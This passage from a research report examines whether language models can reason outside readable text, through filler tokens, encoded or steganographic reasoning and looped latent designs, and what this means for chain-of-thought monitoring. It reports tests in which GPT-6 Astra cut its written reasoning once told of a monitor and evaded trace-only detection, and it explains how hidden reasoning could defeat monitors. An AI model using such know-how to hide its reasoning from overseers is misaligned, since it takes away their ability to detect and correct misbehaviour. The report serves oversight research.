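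Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, designed a task that suits this kind of help. The model sees a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero when it adds each digit separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The dots can each add a different pair of numbers in the same layer, and the next layer can check whether a third number completes any pair.

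A transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters solved lists of six numbers with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it scored 100% with dots. Without dots it scored 66%, which was close to guessing, even though that version had trained for five times as long.

This result required special training, in which half the examples contained dots and the other half contained written solutions that listed the sums of the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen. When they instead used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people reason, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, which matched the results of the filler test by Lanham and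 colleagues. They expected this to change if ordinary text contained enough examples of parallel solutions.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) have since proved, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their construction uses one filler token for each combination of input positions, so checking every triple in a list of 20 items would take 20³, or 8,000, tokens. Each further level of logic in the problem requires another layer, regardless of the number of filler tokens.

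London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, showed that with low numerical precision, the transformers they studied can compute only part of AC0 without filler tokens and all of it with them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold for different kinds of attention and widths, as long as the model has enough memory at each token to keep track of positions.

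If TC0 differs from NC1, as theorists believe, no number of filler dots will let a fixed network track the cups through lists of shuffles of every length. That fits experiments by He and colleagues, in which models did no better than guessing when filler replaced the trace.

### What large models do with filler

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many recent models benefit from filler, although nobody had trained them to use it this way. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer. Dots, lorem ipsum and repeating the problem five times worked about as well.

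The effect was already present in Claude 3 Opus, so it had existed for some time before anyone measured it. However, GPT-4o gained nothing on generated arithmetic problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same problems fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% with repeats. For models that could use repeats, Greenblatt estimated a gain of about 0.4 doublings in the no-CoT time horizon, or about five months of progress at one doubling a year. He could not rule out that the extra tokens helped only with the arithmetic in each problem.

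In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ran a similar test on Astra, adding 10 to 1,000 counting numbers to the prompt. The table gives the change in percentage points, after correction for guessing.

| Task | Without filler | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
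| Hash (a serial calculation) | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Chained lookups | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal reasoning | 99.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Tracking who believes what | 99.0% | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Strategic scheming with numerical answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

In mathematics, filler removed more than half of Astra's errors, compared with about a tenth for Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's test. The gain had levelled off by 1,000 numbers. Astra already got almost everything right on three of the tasks, so filler could hardly help there. It had plenty of room to improve on the hash task but gained little, as expected if filler adds no serial steps. On the scheming test, which has only 106 questions, the drop at 500 numbers could be chance, but the drops at 10 and 100 were too large for that. The researchers did not explain these drops, which, together with Gemini's result,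 suggest that irrelevant tokens can also distract a model.

Filler might work only as a cue, perhaps by making the prompt look like one that calls for a careful answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what happens inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions of this type, and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because a token can draw only on earlier tokens.

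Brauer and colleagues then showed that the dots carried specific intermediate results. They converted the activations at each dot into the words or numbers they most favoured. When the question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not. They also copied the stored values at the dots from one question into the model's run on another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

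The models used filler differently from written working. With filler, the intermediate values for the equations appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison covers one task and relies on inspecting averaged plots, but the result matches what the theory predicts. The equations need a chain of only four steps, which fits easily into about 60 layers, so the large gain from filler does not contradict the limit on depth.

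Models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, was asked to write filler instead of reasoning in words, and did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

Even so, filler replaces only a small part of what a trace does. When He and colleagues swapped reasoning models' traces for filler, mathematics scores fell much further than they would have if the traces had mainly provided room to compute.

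### The sceptics' case

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts that the words in a trace mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling these tokens reasoning. They accept that the tokens improve answers and that a trace may contain passages a person can follow. But they think these passages could be readable by accident, since models imitate the human text they learned from. They object to using the passages to judge whether an answer is right. Their objection does not cover tool calls, which need a meaning outside the model, or research on how the tokens help the network.

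Their best evidence comes from a maze experiment. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Each training example gave the maze, a trace and the correct path. The trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every line.

They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces, so each maze was paired with the trace of a search through a different maze. The table gives the share of new mazes each model solved. All the models had trained on 500,000 mazes without loops.

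| Training data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant traces provided the whole benefit. In a second set of models, trained on a different style of maze, the model trained with irrelevant traces solved 95.4% of the cave-like mazes, while the model trained with correct traces solved 62.1%. Accuracy dipped when only some of the traces came from other mazes, and recovered as their share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

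Reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the match between valid traces and correct answers. One model trained on correct traces improved from solving 41% of loop-free mazes to 64%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 89% to 52%. A model trained on irrelevant traces reached 99.5% without producing any valid traces. Trace length was also a poor indicator of difficulty. Even on an open grid with no walls around the start and goal, a model often wrote an extremely long trace, sometimes until it reached the length limit.

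The group found largely the same pattern when it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on the maze data. In question answering, training on incorrect traces worked even better than training on correct ones. DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces made the best training data for other models, but people rated them the least interpretable. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace works like a learned addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not anyone can understand the trace.

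### How far the maze results reach

These experiments show that a trace can help a model without describing the problem, but it is less clear that this happens in large reasoning models. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and were trained only on mazes. A large model has already learned a language when its reasoning training begins, so "therefore" and "181" affect its next prediction in ways that reflect their ordinary use. Valmeekam and colleagues chose mazes because they consider it nearly impossible to check the natural-language traces of models like R1. They also tested Qwen3-8B, which is closer in size to large reasoning models, but it was imitating traces the researchers supplied. A reasoning model develops its traces by being rewarded for the answers they lead to.

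The gain on the maze task could also have other explanations. An irrelevant trace gives the model many extra positions, so it could be working as filler. The answer is a list of moves that the model writes one at a time, so each move can depend on the earlier ones. Training another model on equally long rows of dots would help show how much of the gain came from the extra positions.

Experiments on larger models show that a trace's content often matters. Jia and Mu changed answers by planting errors, and Macar and colleagues found that copying a trace into a new prompt carried over the influence of a hint. Neither would happen if the text were irrelevant to the answer. These findings are compatible with the narrower warning from Kambhampati and colleagues, because a trace can affect the answer and still mislead its reader.

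*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers a position between the two sides. Removing everything from the traces except numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. The model needed the sequence of intermediate results, but these didn't have to be in ordinary digits. On multiplication of two five-digit numbers, special tokens that each stored a whole number worked better than the original trace, though they did worse on problems with larger stored numbers.

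*State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that a trace carries the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that reading the trace as English may not reveal that state. In the addition example from the start of the report, the model needs 181 in some form it can use later, but not the sentence around it. A monitor would still learn something from the bare number. It would learn much less about a plan whose intermediate results were goals and judgements recorded in the model's own notation.

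### What encoded reasoning would take

Encoded reasoning is text that carries intermediate steps a human reader cannot recover from its ordinary meaning. Schulz (2025) divides it into linguistic drift, where the model's wording gradually moves away from normal usage; steganography, where the text appears to be about something else; and alien reasoning, which proceeds in ways that people do not recognise as reasoning. In all three, unlike with filler, the model chooses each token based on what it has already computed, so filler's limit on serial steps does not apply.

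Steganography is harder to learn than a private code that doesn't have to pass as ordinary text, because the model would have to keep the surface text plausible while solving a hard problem. It would also have little space for hidden content, since most words in a natural sentence are there for other reasons. Errors would compound too. If each hidden result had a 95% chance of surviving, a chain of 40 would succeed only about 13% of the time. Ordinary writing has none of these problems and drift towards shorthand has few, so outcome-based training is unlikely to produce steganography unless something penalises readable reasoning.

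The measurements up to late 2026 also suggest that drift arises more easily than steganography. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored within a point of GPT-5.5 on tests of writing and reading hidden messages without a reasoning trace, even though Astra was far ahead on many other benchmarks. Both models scored well, but passing on a hidden message is easier than carrying out a long calculation inside one.

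OpenAI tested for the harder skill with covert mathematics problems and found no sign of it in Astra. On some of the problems, GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded when asked openly but almost completely failed when it had to solve them covertly. Astra did solve them, but it was noticed every time. This is good evidence about what Astra can do when instructed, but it does not show what a model could learn if training rewarded concealment.

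In tests that AISI ran for OpenAI, Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5. People could generally understand it, but it contained more phrases with unclear meaning, and AISI expected context to explain only some of them. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in the later turns of a long task. A monitor might misread such phrases even without deliberate concealment.

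### Which comes first

Filler is the most immediate threat to the role of readable text, because released models already benefit from it. Filler doesn't have to look odd. Any text that follows the relevant question could in principle provide the extra token positions, and an agent's context is full of files, command output and routine messages. If a model can almost carry out a harmful act without written reasoning, filler might be enough to let it do so.

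Even then, writing less may be simpler for a model. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the researchers merely mentioned the monitor to Astra, it wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts had no trace. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

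The limit on serial steps determines how much readable text filler tokens can replace. Suppose a plan has 40 dependent steps and each takes 10 layers. A model with 100 layers can do 10 steps in one pass, so it has to write down its progress at least three times, even if it also produces a thousand filler dots. That written progress must be either readable or encoded. So only encoded reasoning could remove readable text from long plans, and there is much less evidence of encoded reasoning than of filler.

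The two are connected, though. With three handovers instead of 40, a code that works 95% of the time at each handover would succeed in about 86% of attempts. If better training let the model do each step in 5 layers, it would need only one handover. As models do more in each pass, they have less to encode, and even a crude code or a few ambiguous phrases might be enough.

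## Whether models will reason in activations instead of text

In latent reasoning, a model passes its working from one step to the next as activations, so it doesn't need to encode that working in text. Two designs allow this. One feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input, instead of a token. The other runs the same layers several times before the model writes each token.

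### Feeding the state back in

The top layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which the model normally reduces to a single token before the next pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called Coconut that can skip this step. Coconut writes text until a marker switches it to latent mode. Each pass then takes the previous pass's hidden state as its input, until a second marker switches the model back to text.

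GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learned this in stages. It first learned to solve problems in ordinary written steps. Training then replaced the first written step with one or two latent ones, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. The model was rewarded only for predicting the remaining text, so training didn't specify what a latent step should contain.

| Method | Grade-school mathematics | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
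|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same staged training, with pause tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Solving the logic puzzles requires finding a route through a web of invented categories. Coconut seemed to evaluate several routes at once. In one puzzle, its highest value after the first latent step was 0.33, for one branch, but after the second step it gave 0.87 to a category on another branch. A written trace would have had to name one branch first. Still, this ability explains little of the gain. Pause tokens, which are filler and feed nothing back into the model, did almost as well (fourth row of the table), so the staged training must account for most of the improvement.

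The mathematics results are better evidence for the design. Coconut scored 10 percentage points higher than the pause tokens. It used about 8 tokens, compared with 25 for written reasoning, but scored about 9 points lower.

In a later variant called CODI, a model learns to match the hidden states of a copy that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests CODI and Coconut on three models, the largest of which has 4 billion parameters. SoftThinking, a baseline in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds a blend of tokens back into the model. If the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the next input blends the two in that proportion, which keeps both options open. Sheffield and colleagues do not count such a blend as readable, because nothing in human text corresponds to it. They are most concerned about a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth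 transformer, which can pass an unreadable state through its entire context window.

### Running the same layers again

The second design, recurrent depth, still writes tokens but does more computation before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers turn the text into numbers, four form a block that the model runs repeatedly, and two turn the result into token probabilities. On each loop, the block receives the encoded text and its own previous output, with random numbers in place of that output on the first loop. With 32 loops, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2, or 132, layers before each token.

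Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work at many settings. On grade-school mathematics, it scored zero with one loop and 35% or 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly they graded the answer's format. At the same early point in training, a version trained without looping solved about 2% of the problems, while the looped model solved 9% to 10%. Looping helped less on tasks that needed less reasoning. On a test of completing everyday descriptions, the model nearly reached its best score with 8 loops.

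In these mathematics tests the model also wrote out its working, so looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. A conventional 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text scored 62% to 66%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models on almost ten times as much text, 7.7 trillion tokens. Their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping helped models combine facts, which they need to do to solve problems with several steps, but it did not help them store more facts.

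Ouro can also stop looping early. After each loop, a small part of the network called a gate gives a probability λ of stopping there, and the software ends the loops once

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three loops, the running total is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after the third loop. If the next token is easy to predict, the gate might give 0.85 at once and the model would stop after the first loop.

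Looping saves memory more than computation. Ouro's larger model runs its 2.6 billion parameters four times, so it does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. For the hard mathematics and science tests, Zhu and colleagues used versions of Ouro that they had trained to write out their reasoning.

By 2026 anyone could download and use a looped model. *Abliterating a loop* describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and outscores ordinary models four times its size. Those scores also reflect its training data, so they do not show how much looping contributed. Google researchers had earlier developed Mixture-of-Recursions, which gives each token its own number of loops.

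### The appeal of a wider channel

People who expect latent reasoning to replace reasoning in text often argue that a token carries too little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The hidden state in Geiping and colleagues' model has 5,280 values, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits each, about 5,000 times as much. They call it wasteful to force compute-intensive internal reasoning through a single token, and hope that hidden states can capture spatial or physical intuitions that are hard to put into words.

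The ratio greatly overstates the likely benefit, because a channel's capacity is only an upper limit and many intermediate results are small. For example, recording the order of five cups takes 7 bits, since there are 120 possible orders. One token can hold that, so the other 84,473 bits of capacity don't help with such a task.

Feeding back the hidden state also adds capacity only to the path from the top of the network to the bottom. An ordinary transformer can already pass activations from earlier tokens up to higher layers.

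Text has two other advantages. The model can look up any earlier line of a growing trace, whereas a looped state has a fixed size and each loop overwrites the last. Picking a token also removes small errors, so a written 181 is still exactly 181 a thousand steps later, while activations that pass through the network hundreds of times may drift. The wider channel that activations provide should therefore help most when a model has to keep many rough possibilities open at once, and least in long exact calculations.

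### Obstacles to training

An ordinary model can train on every position in a text at once because all the tokens are already available. A hidden state isn't available until the previous pass has finished, so Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes for n latent steps. Training on 1,000 latent steps would take 1,001 passes, while a written passage of 1,000 tokens takes one. Hao and colleagues list this as an open problem. The disadvantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where models have to write their attempts one token at a time anyway, but a model can still learn from a finished written attempt in a single pass.

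Looped models mostly avoid this problem because during training they can process all tokens in parallel and only have to run the loops in order. This probably helps explain why they have reached larger scales than Coconut. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

Looped models can be unstable to train, however. Geiping and colleagues' first large run failed because each loop mixed the tokens' values together until every token had the same hidden state. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the output of its previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run worked after they changed how the layers rescale their values and lowered the learning rate. Neither problem had appeared in small tests. Zhu and colleagues' model uses a gate to choose how many loops to run. Later loops made better predictions and so received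 more training, which improved them further, until the gate always chose the maximum. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective that rewarded the gate for varying the number of loops.

Latent reasoning also loses the guidance of human writing. Text contains many examples of people reasoning in words, but no examples of useful hidden states. This is why Coconut did worse on mathematics than a model that answers immediately when Hao and colleagues skipped the staged training. Both their method and CODI start from written reasoning. Outcome-based training also relies on words, because it raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. A hidden state that goes straight back into the network has no token probability to raise, so developers would have to add randomness to it or find another method. Looped models avoid both problems because they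 learn from ordinary text and still write tokens.

Debugging would be harder too. An engineer who finds a wrong answer can look for the mistake in a written trace, but would first have to decode a list of 5,280 numbers. Hao and colleagues did convert Coconut's first latent step into words, and often found an intermediate result of the calculation. Ouro can produce a token prediction after every loop, and Zhu and colleagues argue that its internal steps match its final answers better than written reasoning does. But a prediction for a single token gives little idea of why the model is about to write it.

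### How many loops would replace a trace

The longest computation a looped model can run before it writes a token is its number of layers multiplied by its number of loops. Without loops, the 100-layer model from the earlier example can run up to a million layers in a row by writing 10,000 tokens. If each pass runs the layers twice, the model can run 200 layers before each token, which is one five-thousandth of the million. The same million-layer computation would then take 5,000 tokens, so the trace would be half as long but would still carry almost all the reasoning.

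Few traces use their full depth, because much of the text is padding. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 tokens carry a result that later steps need, and each result takes 20 layers to compute. The real chain is then 10,000 layers long. The table gives the smallest number of tokens that could carry each chain.

| Loops per token | Layers before each token | Tokens for a chain of 10,000 layers | Tokens for a chain of 1,000,000 layers |
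|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 32 | 3,200 | 4 | 313 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

If the trace stops being the main route once more than half of the chain fits before a single token, the switch happens at about 50 loops through all 100 layers for the shorter chain and 5,000 for the longer one. Geiping and colleagues looped only four layers, so their 132 layers amount to little more than one pass through this model.

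Some tasks would stop needing a trace much sooner. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can keep track of a changing state, such as the order of the cups, and tell whether two points in a network are connected. If each loop did one round of combining instructions in pairs, 20 loops would handle about a million instructions. Four loops would be enough for the earlier plan of 40 dependent steps, which needs 400 layers.

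Feeding states back raises the limit far more quickly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

where width is the number of values in the hidden state. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (56 + 17 + 17), or 9,000 operations. Looping twice raises it to 18,000, slightly above the deepest open model that reasons in text. A thousand latent steps in the style of Coconut would raise it to 9 million.

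Looping would make long reasoning faster only if a loop accomplished more than a written token does, because 100 loops through the whole network take about as long as writing 100 tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds a full pass through the looped layers, and that in standard implementations the memory for stored values also grows with the number of loops.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

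On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person who knew about its development. This was the first sign that a leading company had used the technique in a flagship model. According to the report, OpenAI was limiting its use of recurrent depth, and the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself.

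Many safety researchers were alarmed before any details were available. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it very bad if true. He had expected AI systems to be misaligned, but he also thought their traces would show it clearly enough that companies and governments would respond. Ryan Greenblatt, among the most worried, noted from the start that the recurrence seemed limited. He most feared that companies would scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in activations.

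Within hours, Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Larsen called this great news and said the design was less bad than he had assumed, but he still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better ways to align and inspect models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw something of a race to the bottom. Greenblatt was mainly concerned about what companies would do next, which a figure for current models could not settle.

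OpenAI confirmed less than The Information had reported. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim notes that Pachocki's post neither denied nor described the use of recurrence, and that when Hashim asked for more, OpenAI referred him back to the post. Pachocki did not say in the post how many loops Astra uses, or whether it was trained with more loops than the released version uses.

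Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is also consistent with a large increase in depth over more recent models. To use invented numbers, if GPT-4 had 100 layers, GPT-5.6 Sol 60, and Astra the equivalent of 180, his statement would be true and Astra would still be three times as deep as its predecessor. His statement can therefore be consistent with Sheffield and colleagues' suggestion that Astra may be two or three times deeper than the models before it.

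Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examined whether looping explains Astra's shorter traces. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the answer is no. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less intermediate reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens. Raschka accepts that extra loops may replace some written tokens, but notes that a larger model has the same effect.

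This is a good reason not to attribute the whole change to looping, but looping may still have contributed. A company can use looping to double a model's depth in one release without adding parameters, whereas Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling takes three to four years to double it.

### Whether a little looping stays little

Researchers who accept Pachocki's figure still disagree about what follows from it. Some think that a small amount of looping is much like adding layers, and that costs will keep the amount small. The published models partly support this view. A model from early 2025 averaged about 32 loops, Ouro used four later that year, and Nanbeige4.2-3B used two. *LoopCoder-v2* recommends looping only once in its full title. Extra loops also stop helping early on easier tasks. But these models are far smaller than Astra, and the early 2025 model looped only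 four layers, so the falling loop counts are weak evidence of what would work best at Astra's scale.

Other researchers are less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Several told Kahn that OpenAI's move could normalize the technique and lead competitors to extend it until no one could read their models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move potentially reckless. Hashim reports that some saw even a small step as breaking a norm against ever trading monitorability for performance. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, warned that models reasoning this way might come to use concepts people don't understand, and that companies would then lose a lot by returning to models that think in words.

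The technical case for a first step is that a company might be able to increase the number of loops after releasing a model, whereas making an ordinary model deeper requires training a new one. Geiping and colleagues' model could run with more loops than it typically used in training, and a similar design might allow the same. A gate that set the number of loops for each token would also keep the cost down. If a model used 100 loops on one token in every thousand and one loop on the rest, it would average about 1.1 loops per token. Its running cost would hardly change, but it could do a lot of unwritten reasoning on a few tokens. The maximum number of loops therefore matters more for oversight than the average.

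A limit on loops may also fail to limit unwritten reasoning if the model can carry its state from one token to the next. Geiping and colleagues tried two shortcuts that allow this. In one, the model starts each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two loops and needed no extra training. In the other, loops share memory. If the memory has room for 16 loops, the 17th overwrites what the first stored, so the first loop on the next token can read the 17th loop's result from the previous token. With either shortcut, a chain of reasoning can continue from token to token while the text is about something else. Geiping and colleagues introduced the shortcuts to save time and memory, and a company could adopt them for the same reasons. Pachocki's figure rules out such a chain only if it covers a whole response rather than a single token.

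The question now extends beyond OpenAI, since ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, led the work on Ouro, and researchers at Meta and Google have published their own designs. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model, doesn't loop the way Ouro does, but it uses a different kind of layer that gives it more depth per layer than standard transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. As of September, there was no joint promise to avoid latent reasoning, and Tomek Korbak was still calling for one.

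The compute required is a serious obstacle to using hundreds of loops for every token, and the published evidence gives no strong reason to expect that soon. It is much less of an obstacle to a few deep pauses, or to passing a state between tokens to save computation. If models stop doing most of their long reasoning in text, one of those changes seems a more likely cause than a steady rise from two loops to five thousand.

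## Dated forecasts and a projection worked through

The best-known date for a switch to latent reasoning comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company adds a "higher-bandwidth thought process" to its models' written scratchpad in March 2027. When The Information reported on Astra's design in September 2026, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that events were moving faster than the scenario. He withdrew most of his alarm after Pachocki described Astra's depth. Running some layers more than once is much less than what the scenario describes, so the forecast remains unresolved, with about three months left.

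### Forecasts about unwritten reasoning

In June 2026, Ward and colleagues forecast how their *Think Fast* results would develop. Their median prediction was that the no-CoT time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* had estimated that Astra's horizon was probably between 8 minutes and an hour. Even the low end of that range passes the 7-minute forecast more than a year early, and the 30-minute forecast may also have come true, more than three years early.

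The forecasts followed the trend closely. Going from GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings, or one about every 13 months over the 44 months then left in the decade. Greenblatt's mathematics trend was also too low. It started from 3.5 minutes in late 2025 and doubled every nine months, which gives about 7 minutes by September 2026, when different tests put Astra's mathematics horizon at 24 to 40 minutes. Mowshowitz wrote that month that, as far as he could tell, nobody had predicted such a large fall in monitorability.

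The newest projection comes from draganover's December 2026 analysis of perplexity. According to Barlark's summary, models will do hour-long tasks without visible reasoning by 2027 if the trend holds. The analysis gives 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, which is 1.3 doublings short of an hour. At one doubling a year, models would reach an hour around March 2028. Reaching it before the end of 2027 would require a doubling about every ten months, so the projection assumes that growth has sped up.

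overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the log-perplexity figures Pachocki published for models on OpenAI's main evaluation data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That range is 0.06 to 0.08 below the mathematics model, roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If perplexity drives what models can do without chain of thought, another improvement of that size could matter a great deal. But he gave no date for any change in what models can do without it.

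In September 2026, Mowshowitz thought that if general progress explains Astra's decline, CoT monitoring is unlikely to last beyond September 2027 without active improvement, and might not last until March. His forecast is hard to score because he did not define what would count as lasting. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading such monitoring in some tests, which is consistent with his forecast. A fair test in September 2027 would be whether a monitor that reads only the trace still catches most misbehaviour that a model could have carried out without writing down its reasoning.

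People who expect written reasoning to last have mostly argued from theory and design, and seldom given dates. One small prediction on their side has held up so far. Before OpenAI commented on Astra's design, a researcher who posts as xuan thought it quite unlikely that the model ran close to 100 passes' worth of computation before each token, because such models are hard to train. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth was consistent with this.

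### Forecasts about work with written reasoning

Forecasters have also underestimated what models can do when they are free to write. The standard measure is the 50% time horizon described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and fits the same kind of curve as Ward and colleagues, but for agents that can reason and use tools. Each task must be a single piece of work that can't be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The measure is therefore relevant to chains of dependent steps, for which models should need text.

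In January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Anthropic's next model, released two and a half months after the five-hour one, reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the result matched Cotra's 80th percentile more than a month before the end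 of the year, although METR had added longer tasks since her forecast.

Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons* had already reported that pace early in 2026, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast extends through 2027.

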